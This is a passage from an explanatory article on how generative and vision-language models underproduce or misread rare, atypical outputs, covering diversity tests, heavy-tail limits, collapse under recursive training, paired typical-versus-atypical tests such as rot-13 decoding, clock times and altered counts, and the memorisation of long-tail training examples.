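All of these scores reduce the comparison to one number. Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, instead train a network to estimate, for each possible output x,

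r(x) = p(x) / (½p(x) + ½q(x))

where p is the reference density and q is the model's. The ratio is 1 where the two agree, approaches 2 where the model produces too little, and approaches 0 where it produces too much. If a model makes square dials 1% of the time instead of 5%, the ratio for square dials is 0.05/0.03, or about 1.67, while for round ones it is 0.98. The tester can then look at the outputs with the highest ratios and see what they have in common. The estimates are least reliable where data are scarce, so a high ratio for a rare kind of output should prompt a direct count.

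### Looking for duplicates

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, based a test of variety on the fact that, among 23 people, two are slightly more likely than not to share a birthday. The tester draws a batch of outputs, has a program find the 20 most similar pairs, and checks by eye whether any are near-duplicates. Repeating this with new batches shows how large a batch must be before a duplicate is more likely than not.

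If a generator chooses uniformly among D distinct outputs, a batch of s outputs contains a duplicate with probability of about 1 − exp(−s²/2D). Setting this to one half gives D = s²/(2 ln 2). So if a batch of 400 has even odds of containing a duplicate, the generator has about 115,000 distinct outputs.

Arora and Zhang got that result for DCGAN, an early image GAN they trained on just over 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Another design, ALI, needed batches of about 1,000, which implies roughly 720,000 distinct faces. (Arora and Zhang use the rougher estimate s², which gives 160,000 for DCGAN and a million for ALI.) A GAN trained on CIFAR-10 needed batches of 500 for birds but only 50 for cars. Under the uniform assumption, this GAN could draw about 1,800 different cars, although the dataset contains 6,000 photographs of them. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image,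 so the GAN was not simply copying its data.

The uniform assumption can be badly wrong. If a model produces one image 10% of the time, a batch of 20 will contain that image at least twice about 61% of the time, however varied the other outputs are. Arora and Zhang reply that such an imbalance would itself be a fault.

A bigger limitation for judging rare outputs is that most duplicates are common outputs. If a generator stopped producing a group that makes up 5% of the reference distribution, the estimate of D would fall by at most about 10%. The test can therefore detect severe mode collapse, but it provides very little information about the tail.

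### Mode dropping in GANs and in later models

GANs are the classic example of models that drop modes, partly because a generator can do well against the discriminator with a limited range of convincing images. An earlier theoretical analysis by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues showed that training can come close to its optimum even if the generator produces only a limited number of different images, roughly proportional to the size of the discriminator. In what they call a crude first test, Arora and Zhang enlarged the discriminator of a DCGAN in steps and found that the variety of images grew almost linearly before levelling off.

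Salvy and colleagues compared generators on four image datasets and found that diffusion models, a later family, consistently outperformed GANs. On ImageNet, the GANs had clipped densities between 0.12 and 0.15, while the diffusion models ranged from 0.17 to 1.00, with the guided model scoring highest. The best scores on CIFAR-10 were only about 0.4. A set of 40% real images and 60% noise would get the same score, but this doesn't mean that 60% of the model's images were noise.

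Xu and colleagues examined a variational autoencoder (a model that learns to compress and reconstruct images), a GAN, a diffusion model and a flow-matching model. Generators with good fidelity and coverage still produced too many outputs in some regions, even for handwritten digits.

The models in these comparisons date from 2023 or earlier. Cazzaniga's clock images show that some newer models still lack variety, though the training data may partly explain this. Developers also apply preference tuning to many current models, which can reduce variety further.

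### The light-tail theorem

For numerical data such as financial returns, the tail consists of values far from the centre. A distribution has light tails if the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially fast with distance from the centre, and heavy tails if it falls more slowly.

Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, proved that a broad class of generators can produce only light tails. They make two assumptions. The generator's random input z has a Gaussian distribution, and the trained network f is Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant L, moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most L times d. Any network of finite size with finite weights and standard activation functions satisfies the second assumption. Then, along any direction u,

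Pr(|u · (f(z) − E f(z))| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/C²)

where E f(z) is the average output and C depends on L, the spread of the input and the number of output dimensions. A Gaussian input almost never lands far from its centre, and the network can stretch distances only by a fixed factor, so the output almost never lands far from its own centre. More data or a larger network may increase C, but the tail remains light. The basic point is older: *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) credits Priyank Jaini and colleagues with proving in 2020 that Lipschitz maps preserve light tails.

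Tam and Dunson extend the result to diffusion models by treating the starting noise and the noise added between steps as one long Gaussian vector, and the whole sequence of steps as one Lipschitz function of that vector. The function's stretching factor is the product of the factors for the individual steps, and the same kind of bound applies.

They tested this on 10,000 points from a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution. Its tails are so heavy that about six of the points should have a first coordinate more than 1,000 units from the centre. Several GANs and a diffusion model matched the middle of the data well but produced no outliers. A GAN trained on daily returns of two American stock indices from 2008 to 2024 reproduced the correlation between them, but its returns were much more concentrated than the real ones.

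Tam and Dunson point out that the theorem doesn't restrict the centre of the distribution, so ordinary samples can still look right. C can be very large, especially when it includes a product over hundreds of steps, so the bound may matter only for values more extreme than anyone will ever draw. The theorem also has little bearing on rare kinds of photograph. Pixel values have fixed limits, so every distribution of photographs has light tails in this sense, and a clock at 6:50 may be no further from the average image than one at 10:10. The theorem also doesn't cover most language models, because they don't start from Gaussian noise.

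In *Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets*, Yu and Yu (2026) show that an ordinary Gaussian diffusion model can still approach a heavy-tailed distribution as the training data grow, if the error is measured by total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. The results are compatible because never producing a one-in-a-million event adds only a millionth to this error, even if that event is an insurer's main reason for using the model.

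A natural remedy is to start from heavy-tailed noise. *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (2026) finds that this gives the sampling process a much better starting point, but that errors in what the network has learned accumulate over the steps and can outweigh the gain when data are limited.

### Training on generated data

Training a model on the outputs of earlier models can also make it lose the tails of its distribution. A single Gaussian can show this. We draw 100 numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, then use their mean and variance to define a new Gaussian. We draw 100 numbers from that one and repeat the process.

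Dividing by 99 instead of 100 makes the variance estimate unbiased, so the expected variance stays at exactly 1 however long the chain runs. But after 100 rounds, the median variance is about 0.36.

The variance can stay the same on average yet shrink in most chains because each round multiplies it by a random factor. A 10% fall followed by a 10% rise, for example, leaves 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of the original. The factor here is a chi-squared variable with 99 degrees of freedom, divided by 99. It averages 1, but its natural logarithm averages about −0.0101. Over 100 rounds the logarithms add up to about −1.01 on average, so a typical chain ends with about e^−1.01 = 0.36 of its original variance. About a quarter of chains finish with a variance above 1, sometimes far above it, which keeps the average up.

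In a chain with a variance of 0.36, the share of values more than two original standard deviations from the centre would fall from 4.6% in the first distribution to about 0.1% in the last if the centre did not move. However, the centre typically moves by about one original standard deviation over 100 rounds.

Larger samples slow the process. With 10,000 numbers per round, the median variance takes about 10,000 rounds to fall as far. *Simulating 'tail Collapse' in R*, a web page with code for such chains, shows the standard deviation shrinking at every sample size tested, but it also says the setup is nothing like how developers train and use generative models.

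The main difference is that developers don't have to discard the real data. If 50 of the 100 numbers in each round come from the original distribution, they pull the variance back towards 1, and it stays within about a third of that value in most rounds. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) derives a similar result for diffusion models. If a fraction α of each round's training data is fresh, an error from m rounds ago has a weight of (1 − α) to the power of 2m in the current divergence. An error from ten rounds ago therefore keeps 12% of its original weight with 10% fresh data, and about a millionth with 50%. The result assumes that each round's error is small. The divergence never disappears if new errors of the same size keep arising.

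Khelifa and colleagues also ran 20 rounds of retraining on artificial data with several clusters. With 90% fresh data, the distribution remained stable. With 50%, it spread noticeably but kept its structure, and with 10%, it gradually dispersed. A tester who expects retraining always to reduce variety would miss outputs spreading into places where the original distribution had little or nothing.

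No proportion of real data is safe in every setting. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) describes earlier studies in which a small share of generated data did serious damage, others in which real data limited or prevented collapse, and some in which carefully used generated data helped. It also shows that the common practice of ending denoising slightly early is enough by itself to make the distribution drift over repeated rounds of training.

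Rare groups can deteriorate even when fresh data arrive every round. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained small models six times on sets of 128 examples. In one experiment with two-dimensional data, 40 of the 128 examples were fresh, the rare group made up 5% of the original distribution, and the researchers added noise to the generated examples before reusing them. They counted a run as a failure if the group's central region ended with less than half its proper share. By that measure, 26% of runs failed at one noise level and 44% at a lower one. Five per cent of 128 is about six examples, so chance can remove much of the group in a single round. Larger training sets should reduce that risk.

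Their experiment with pictures of clothing shows that a simple count of a rare group can miss the loss of its most typical examples. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, the rare group, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their reference share. The added noise had scattered the real bag shapes and changed other items enough that the classifier labelled them as bags. A tester who counts a rare group should therefore also count its most typical examples, using a stricter threshold, and compare both counts with the reference.

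## Checking whether an atypical output can be had on request

A generator that almost never produces a square clock by default may still draw one perfectly when asked. To find out, the tester has to request atypical outputs rather than count how often they appear unrequested. The tester also needs to make comparable typical requests, because a low score on clocks showing 6:50 isn't evidence of a particular weakness with atypical outputs if the model does just as badly on clocks showing the more typical 10:10.

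### The paired test

In a paired test, the tester writes each item in two versions that differ only in how typical the correct answer is. One version might ask for a wall clock showing 10:10 and the other for the same clock showing 6:50. The tester then compares the model's accuracy on the two versions.

Suppose a model gets both versions right in 120 of 200 pairs, only the typical version in 50, only the atypical version in 10, and neither in 20. Its accuracy is 85% on typical answers and 65% on atypical ones. The gap is 20 points, with a standard error of

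√(50 + 10 − (50 − 10)²/200) / 200 = 0.036,

or 3.6 points. Two unrelated sets of 200 items with the same accuracies would give a standard error of 4.2 points, so pairing makes the test slightly more precise. Its main benefit is that it removes many other explanations for the gap. Several can remain even in a careful design.

| Confound | How it can produce a gap | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | The atypical answer takes more work, however common it is | Choose a task that one procedure solves for every item, and check that people do equally well on both versions |
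| Length | A longer answer gives the model more chances to go wrong | Match the number of words and letters |
| Tokenisation | Rare words often split into more tokens | Match the number of tokens, and test separately whether the model can spell the words |
| Grader bias | The grader expects the usual answer and misreads unusual ones | Hide the request from the grader, and have people check a sample of both versions |
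| Guessing | A model that always gives the usual answer gets full marks on typical items | Record what the wrong answers are |

Grader bias can create a large gap by itself. Suppose 90% of a model's images are correct in both the typical and atypical versions, and the grader never accepts an incorrect one. If the grader accepts 99% of the correct typical images but only 80% of the correct atypical ones, measured accuracy is 89% for typical images and 72% for atypical ones.

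Wrong answers to the atypical items are worth recording because they show how the model is failing. If most of them are the typical answer, the model is defaulting to common answers. If they vary widely, the task is probably just hard.

### Decoding a cipher

The best-known paired tests of language models are from before 2025, so their figures are outdated, but their design is still worth copying. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode sentences written in rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Moving each letter back 13 places decodes every sentence, whatever it says.

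The high-probability set was 100 sentences from a news site. The medium-probability set was the same sentences with some words replaced by others that were grammatical but unlikely in context, and that had the same number of letters and tokens. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" The low-probability set was the medium set with the words of each sentence shuffled, except the first and last.

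GPT-4 decoded 51% of the high-probability sentences and 13% of the low-probability ones. For both models, accuracy rose with the log-probability of the answer. The low-probability sentences were shuffled, so they were correct answers to the puzzle but not well-formed sentences. The medium-probability set is therefore closer to what "atypical" means here.

Language models process tokens rather than letters, so McCoy and colleagues checked whether the test was fair by asking both models to spell 1,000 words that were single tokens. GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of them correctly, which shows that it knew their letters.

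The effect extended beyond ciphers. GPT-4 reversed the order of a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it was improbable. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a counting test with an even larger gap. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 and only 17% of the time when there were 29. Counting 29 letters is no harder than counting 30, but the number 30 is much more common in ordinary text. Guessing probably inflates the higher score, since a model that answers "30" whenever it is unsure will be right about lists of 30.

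The task itself can also be rare, and a tester should vary its rarity separately. GPT-4 translated sentences into ordinary Pig Latin with 42% accuracy and into a rare variant with 23%. It also tried to decode a cipher that shifts letters by 12 places, which is more than 100 times less common online than rot-13. It turned a sentence about something not having been planned from the start into a fluent but wrong one: "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

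### Why common answers have an advantage

McCoy and colleagues explain these results with Bayes' rule. A language model looks for an output that is probable given the input, and

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the ciphertext, and the second measures how common the candidate is. Only one sentence fits a given ciphertext, so the first factor should be zero for every other candidate, and the second shouldn't matter. But a trained network only approximates the first factor, so several candidates keep some probability, and the common ones get an advantage.

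The ciphertext "pbg" is "cot" in rot-13, while "cat" would be "png". Suppose a model is slightly unsure of the middle letter, so it gives "pbg" a probability of 0.9 if the word is "cot" and 0.02 if the word is "cat". Suppose also that "cat" is 100 times as common as "cot". Multiplying each probability by the word's relative frequency gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "cot" and 0.02 × 100 = 2 for "cat", so the probability of "cot" is 0.9/2.9, or 31%.

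Now let the ciphertext be "png", with the same uncertainty. The weights are 0.9 × 100 = 90 for "cat" and 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 for "cot", so "cat" has a probability of 99.98%. The model reads both ciphertexts equally well, yet it almost always gets the common word and usually misses the rare one. If it always chose the more probable word, it would never get "cot".

The advantage shrinks as the reading improves. If the model's 0.02 falls to 0.001, the weights for "pbg" become 0.9 and 0.1, and "cot" gets 90%. Favouring common words is also sensible when a letter is illegible, provided words appear in use about as often as they did in training.

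McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave roughly as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does it. They also expect the effect because a model sees fewer enciphered copies of rare words during training and so learns less about them. That reason applies to rare inputs as well as rare outputs, while the Bayesian one applies only to outputs. When GPT-4 had to encode sentences instead of decoding them, its accuracy was 21% for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones. This difference is smaller than for decoding, which is consistent with both causes contributing, though low scores also leave less room for a difference.

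### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which should help them decode ciphers more accurately. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated part of the study with a preview of o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. Both scores were far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them was no smaller than GPT-4's. Accuracy also depended on the probability of the answer in three other tasks: Pig Latin, reversing lists, and swapping words such as "the" with the word before them.

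In the first tests by McCoy and colleagues, o1 got nearly everything right on both common and rare tasks, so the tests could hardly have shown a difference. The researchers then made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It was also better at decoding sentences whose letters had been shifted by 13 places than by 12, but only when the decoded sentence was improbable.

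When a model is almost always right on both typical and atypical tasks, the number of tokens it uses while reasoning can still show a difference between them. o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. It also generally used more tokens for improbable answers. A tester can apply the same measure to any model whose provider reports the length of its reasoning.

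o1 is now two generations or more out of date, and a current reasoning model may decode short rot-13 messages without error. A tester who wants to use the cipher today should therefore expect to lengthen the messages, or choose a rarer shift, until the model makes enough mistakes to compare.

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, tested eight recent models on probability problems, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy was 0.96 on 50 textbook exercises but 0.59 on 20 problems where the intuitive answer is wrong. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking did best on the counterintuitive problems, scoring 0.84. The two sets contain different problems, and the researchers chose the counterintuitive ones to mislead, so the difference in accuracy may reflect difficulty as much as typicality.

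Their comparison of famous paradoxes with disguised versions is closer to a paired test, because each disguise changes the story but keeps the mathematical structure. Accuracy fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised versions. Some of the stronger models still identified the original puzzle, so a better disguise might have lowered the scores further.

In the classic Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, the host opens another that doesn't hide the car, and the contestant does better by switching. In an altered version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, and the contestant wants the valuable sheep. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens a door at random from the unchosen ones that hide a sheep, and reveals the ordinary one. The contestant now does better by not switching.

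If the contestant's door hides the valuable sheep, the host had to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host could have revealed either sheep, and would have picked the ordinary one half the time. The contestant's door is therefore twice as likely to hide the valuable sheep as the car, which favours staying. Several models told the contestant to switch, which is the right answer to the standard problem that appears in many textbooks.

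### Clocks at other times

Cazzaniga, the independent researcher who tested 52 image models on clocks, compared four kinds of request. Each image contained three wristwatches, wall clocks or alarm clocks in a row. The description of the clocks, scene, lighting and camera stayed the same, and only the request about the time changed. The times were always 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, and their order rotated between rounds.

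All 52 models received the request that specified no time, but only the 20 current ones received the other three requests. Each of those 20 produced nine images per request, with the following results.

| Request | All three clocks right | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | no target | 69% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Hands described in words | 30% | 18% |
| The same words plus a drawn dial | 75% | 2% |

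Two of the 20 models don't accept a drawing as a general reference, so the last row covers 18. With digits alone, 38% of those 18 models' images were fully correct. Adding the drawing and its description raised that share by 37 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 28 to 45. Treating the 18 models as a sample of similar models widens the interval to 21 to 54 points.

Describing the exact positions of the clock hands in words did not help. For 2:35, the prompt put the hour hand seven twelfths of the way from the 2 to the 3 and the minute hand at the 7. The share of correct images was 4 percentage points lower than when the prompt gave the time in digits, with an interval from 10 points lower to 1 point higher.

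Cazzaniga had two AI models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, read copies of the images with coded file names. They weren't told which model had made an image, what the prompt had requested or what the test was for. They reported where each hand pointed, and fixed rules then determined whether the time was right. A Google model gave a third reading when the first two led to different verdicts, and Cazzaniga decided the 20 of 5,385 dials that were still unresolved. This kept the requested time from biasing the readings, but both models could still tend to read a distorted dial as 10:10.

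None of the prompts asked for 10:10, so the study is not quite a paired test, but the errors partly make up for this. When the prompts gave times in digits, 309 of 540 dials were wrong, and 136 of those (44%) showed 10:10. Randomly placed hands would count as 10:10 only about 1% of the time, so the models clearly fall back on the typical clock. But more than half of the errors were of other kinds, including 26 dials with the hour and minute hands swapped, so the models also have some trouble placing clock hands at all.

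A prompt asking for 10:10 would have allowed a comparison between requests for typical and atypical times, but some models would have scored 100% without following the prompt. MAI Image 2.5, Flux.2 Pro and Flux.2 Max drew only 10:10, whether the prompt gave no time, a time in digits or a time in words.

Few of the 20 models scored near the 34% average. When the request gave the time in digits, three models got every image right and 11 got none. GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew every requested time with all three kinds of timed request, and did so again on a second platform. Each made 27 images from digits without a failure, so the tester can be 95% confident that each model's failure rate is below about 11%, though only for these three times and scenes.

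Of the 11 models that failed completely when the time was given in digits, nine also accept a drawing. When given one, MAI Image 2.5 and Seedream 5 Lite got all nine images right, while Krea 2 still got none. In an earlier pilot, six images showed the requested time in writing on the dial or in a date window, but the hands stayed at 10:10. Cazzaniga suggests that the models register the time as text but have trouble turning it into hand positions, especially when this goes against a strong tendency.

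That explanation would fit the improvement seen with a drawing, but the drawing also changed how some of the clocks looked. Cazzaniga proposes separating the two effects by attaching either the same diagram without hands or a reference in the photographic style of the final image. Testing a prompt with digits and a drawing would also show whether the verbal description contributes anything.

The second platform gave similar results for the 12 models it shares with the first: 54% with digits, 50% with words and 81% with the drawing. The results are therefore unlikely to be specific to one platform, but the second platform adds no new models.

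The older models that Güzelant and colleagues tested placed both clock hands within 6° of the requested time in fewer than 1% of images, so the team tried to fix the problem by training. They converted each time into two angles, such as 77.5° for the hour hand and 210° for the minute hand at 2:35. They then replaced each angle with its sine and cosine, so that 359° and 1° would be treated as close together, and used a small network to turn these numbers into two artificial words for the prompt, one for each hand. They trained this network and some components added to Stable Diffusion 2.1 on clocks with known times, then trained them further to favour correctly placed hands over swapped ones.

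Accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on the method of reading the clocks. This improvement is harder to interpret than Cazzaniga's because the researchers changed both the request and the model.

### Pictures that contradict experience

Clocks showing 6:50 are rare in advertisements but common in real life. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) instead asked for images that no camera could have taken. They wrote 1,092 scenarios, each with three prompts. The first prompt follows the real laws of nature or society, the second changes a law and describes the visible result, and the third makes the same change but leaves the model to work out the result.

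Two vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, scored pictures from 14 generators on a scale from 0 to 1. Every generator scored lower when the prompt changed a law. With Gemini-3-Pro as the judge, the four closed generators averaged 0.90 on the ordinary prompts, 0.72 when the prompt described the altered result, and 0.59 when it did not. The ten open generators averaged 0.74, 0.33 and 0.19 on the same three kinds of prompt.

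The scoring rule exaggerates these gaps. If a model's ordinary image for a scenario scored below 0.5, Lei and colleagues set both of its altered scores to zero. This affects weak models most, because they fail the ordinary prompt more often. The judges also agreed with people less on the altered images than overall.

Smaller experiments on the ten open models give a better idea of how much typicality itself matters. On prompts that require little reasoning, the models averaged about 0.85 when asked for pairs of things that rarely appear together and 0.97 for common pairs. This drop is much smaller than in the main test.

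In another experiment, the models had to draw simple symbols according to either a real rule or an altered one, such as gravity pulling to the left. They averaged 0.38 with real rules and 0.33 with altered ones, so most of the failure comes from applying any rule at all. A tester who saw only the altered-rule score might wrongly blame the strangeness of the request.

Lei and colleagues also replaced the names of objects or attributes with descriptions, to test whether the names were causing the models to produce the typical image. This raised every model's score on the altered prompts, but only by 0.01 to 0.09. The names seem to account for only a small part of the problem.

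### Counting an unusual number of ears

Vision-language models also fall back on typical outputs. When one counts the ears in a picture of a rabbit, for example, the typical output is "two". In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images to test what happens when the picture contradicts the usual count. For each pair, they generated an ordinary image and used an image editor to change the number of one feature, in one case giving a rabbit four ears. They checked every pair by hand.

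Sixteen models answered multiple-choice questions about the pairs, with their reasoning modes switched off. They averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, so the altered images were not much harder to see. The human scores come from majority votes among 25 people who saw each image for a few seconds, so a single person would probably have made more mistakes.

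The usual count made up 77% of the errors on altered images. With four options, random errors would be the usual count about a third of the time. When the models had to supply the number themselves, accuracy was 46.8% and about three-quarters of the errors were again the usual count, so the multiple-choice format did not cause the problem.

Accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of accuracy on altered ones. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered images, while Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6%. Models also wrongly gave the usual count more often when a part had been removed (64% to 67% of images) than when one had been added (22% to 36%).

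Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways of finding the cause:

- Replacing the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference. The models recognise the subject from the picture.
- Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points.
- Warning the models that some images were altered also raised it by 4.3 points.
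- Switching on the reasoning mode of four models raised their accuracy by 3.8 points.
- Making 14 open models give more weight to the relevant part of the image raised accuracy by 3.3 points. The researchers picked the best of 12 settings for each model, so this is closer to an upper limit than a typical gain.

They conclude that the models recognise the subject, recall its usual count, and underuse visual evidence that is partly available inside the network. Each result fits that explanation, but none of the changes closed more than about a tenth of the 42-point gap, so most of the gap still has no demonstrated cause.

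An earlier study, *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), found an even more extreme failure. It tested five leading models of that year on pictures of familiar things and then on altered versions. All five answered every question about the originals correctly. On the altered versions, their average accuracy was 2.12% for animals with an extra leg and 17.05% across seven kinds of task, which included logos, flags and game boards. About 76% of their answers matched the usual but wrong answer the researchers had predicted.

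Vo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the output of a model's image encoder. It was right 95.26% of the time on the leg-counting task. The encoder's output therefore contained the information about the extra leg, and the model failed to use it later. This supports what Alzahrani and colleagues concluded from their attention experiment.

The studies differ on how much the background matters. Removing it raised accuracy by 21 points in the earlier study, far more than blurring did in the later one. This may be because the tasks differed: a bird can still be recognised in a blurred picture by the shape of its legs, while a logo or a flag loses much of what makes it recognisable when its background is removed.

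The two studies' results, 2% and almost 50%, can't be read as progress because the images, edits and question formats differ. People with limited time scored as low as about 45% on parts of the earlier test, so some of its tasks were not easy. Still, that test's leg-counting result is hard to attribute to poor visual perception, given what the classifier could extract.

### How much depends on the model and the request

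In tests of decoding, drawing and counting alike, models as a group did better when the right answer was common. When it was uncommon, they often gave the common answer instead. The Bayesian account predicts this pattern for any system that learns what is common and interprets its instructions imperfectly.

The size of the gap is much less stable, even for one model. In Lei and colleagues' comparison, Nano Banana Pro scored highest on altered worlds under both judges. But in Cazzaniga's main test, it got none of nine clock images right from digits and only one right with a drawing. Good performance on one kind of atypical request is therefore weak evidence of good performance on another.

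Larger models counted better in most of the families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, but in the two families that Vo and colleagues examined, larger models tended to do worse. Extra reasoning usually helps, though sometimes only a little. In the earlier counting study, accuracy rose to about 40% as models without tools used more reasoning tokens, then fell when they used still more.

The clock tests show that the form of the request can matter more than any of this, though only some changes help. On average, describing the time precisely in words worked no better than giving it in digits. Supplying a drawing took two models from no correct images to nine out of nine, and it partly helped six others that had failed with digits. Before concluding that a model can't produce an atypical output, a tester should try at least one request that presents the target in a different medium. The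 tester should report the plain request's score separately, because most users will never attach a diagram, and a model that can produce the output only with one isn't reliable for them.

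## Telling whether rare examples were learned, memorised or missed

A model may fail on an atypical request because of how it learned from the few similar examples in its training data. It may have found a pattern that also fits new cases, memorised the examples so that it gets those right but little else like them, or missed them altogether. It is useful to know which happened, because more varied data might help with memorised examples, while missed ones may need a larger model or more repetition.

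Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, because each training image has one correct label and researchers can retrain a small classifier thousands of times with and without a given image. The main experiments, from 2019 and 2020, used convolutional networks, the standard design at the time.

### How a classifier arranges a category

The last step of a classifier is a linear one, which computes the label from the image's features. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, tracked these features in three kinds of network on seven image datasets. They kept training long after the networks labelled practically every training image correctly, and found a pattern they call neural collapse:

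- The features of all the training images in a class converge on their average, the class centre.
- The class centres become equally far from their common average and from one another. With ten classes, the angle between any two approaches about 96°, the widest that equal spacing allows.
- The weights that the final step uses for each class line up with that class's centre.
- The network ends up choosing whichever class centre is nearest.

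*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes this as a structured and often beneficial arrangement. Despite the name, it is unrelated to mode collapse or to the loss of variety that can come from training on generated data.

A network trained this far puts an unusual training image almost exactly where it puts an ordinary one, so measuring how far a training image lies from its class centre may not reveal that the network memorised it. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that the collapse does not appear on test images, and that in several settings more collapse on the training images went with worse test performance.

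Papyan and colleagues also gave every class the same number of images. In 2021, Cong Fang and colleagues showed that when some classes have far more examples than others, the final weights for the rare classes can become identical, so the network cannot tell those classes apart.

### Ranking examples from central to outlying

In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (2019), Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot compared five ways to score how well a dataset represents each of its examples.

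| Score | What the researchers measured | Result for a central example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary distance | The smallest change to the image that changes its label | It takes a larger change |
| Holdout retraining | How much the prediction shifts after further training on other data | The prediction barely shifts |
| Ensemble agreement | How closely models of different sizes agree | They agree |
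| Confidence | The average confidence of those models | It is high |
| Private training | How much noise training can include before models get the image wrong | The label survives more noise |

The five scores correlated strongly overall, so prototypes tended to lie far from the boundary between classes and outliers close to it. One exception was handwritten 1s, which scored very high on confidence even though small changes were enough to turn them into other digits.

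Carlini and colleagues then showed 400 people grids of nine random images from one class. Each person picked either the best or the worst example, and the choices broadly followed all five scores. When 50 people saw the same grids, 80% agreed on the worst image but only 27% agreed on the best, compared with 11% expected from random choice. Testers can therefore expect people to confirm outliers more readily than prototypes.

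Disagreements between the scores can also help identify memorised examples. Some pictures labelled "shirt" looked like dresses or shorts. The ensemble was confident about them, but they lay close to the boundary, and models trained with noise got them wrong. Carlini and colleagues call these images memorised exceptions, because a model could become confident about them only by memorising them.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, ranked examples by how well models do on them without having trained on them. For an image x with label y, their consistency score is

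C(x, y) = average over n of Pr(a model trained on n other examples labels x as y).

An image of an ordinary car scores near 1 because even a small training set contains many similar cars. Researchers trained 2,000 models on CIFAR-10 at each of nine training-set sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data. The lowest-ranked images in CIFAR-10 and a related dataset included mislabelled pictures, ambiguous ones, and valid but atypical ones such as a burning forest and a fallen bottle. Models often got these images wrong even with 90% of the data, and more data sometimes made them worse at classifying the ambiguous ones, much as children start to say "goed" after learning the rule for regular verbs.

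Few testers can train the thousands of models needed to compute the consistency score, but how quickly a model learns an example is a good substitute. On CIFAR-10, a model's average confidence in the correct label during training had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the score. Distances between raw pixels were almost useless, with correlations of at most about 0.15.

The order in which a network learns examples depends partly on its architecture. Carlini and colleagues rejected this order as a score because different architectures gave different orders. Jiang and colleagues found correlations above 0.91 between the consistency scores of four convolutional networks, and *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, also reports a consistent order among similar architectures. Computing the scores with the same kind of network as the one under test would be safest.

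A low score doesn't show whether an example is worth keeping. When Jiang and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked images from a set of house numbers, accuracy first rose because many of those images were mislabelled. After about 10,000 removals, accuracy fell because they had started removing rare but correctly labelled images.

### Why a long tail rewards memorising

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a learner may have to memorise even mislabelled images to get the best accuracy on new data.

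In his model, each class is a mixture of many distinct kinds, just as "bird" covers many species seen from many angles. A few kinds are common and many are rare. The learner can't predict a kind's label until it has trained on at least one example of that kind. The important kinds are the many that appear exactly once in the training data.

Suppose one kind of image appears once in a training set of 50,000. If that kind also makes up one in 50,000 images outside the training set, memorising its label will help with future images of that kind. If it makes up one in five million, memorising the label gains practically nothing. The training set contains one image in either case, so the learner has no way to distinguish them and has to memorise the useless examples to keep the useful ones.

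Feldman proved that

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples the model gets wrong).

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind, given that it appeared exactly once:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

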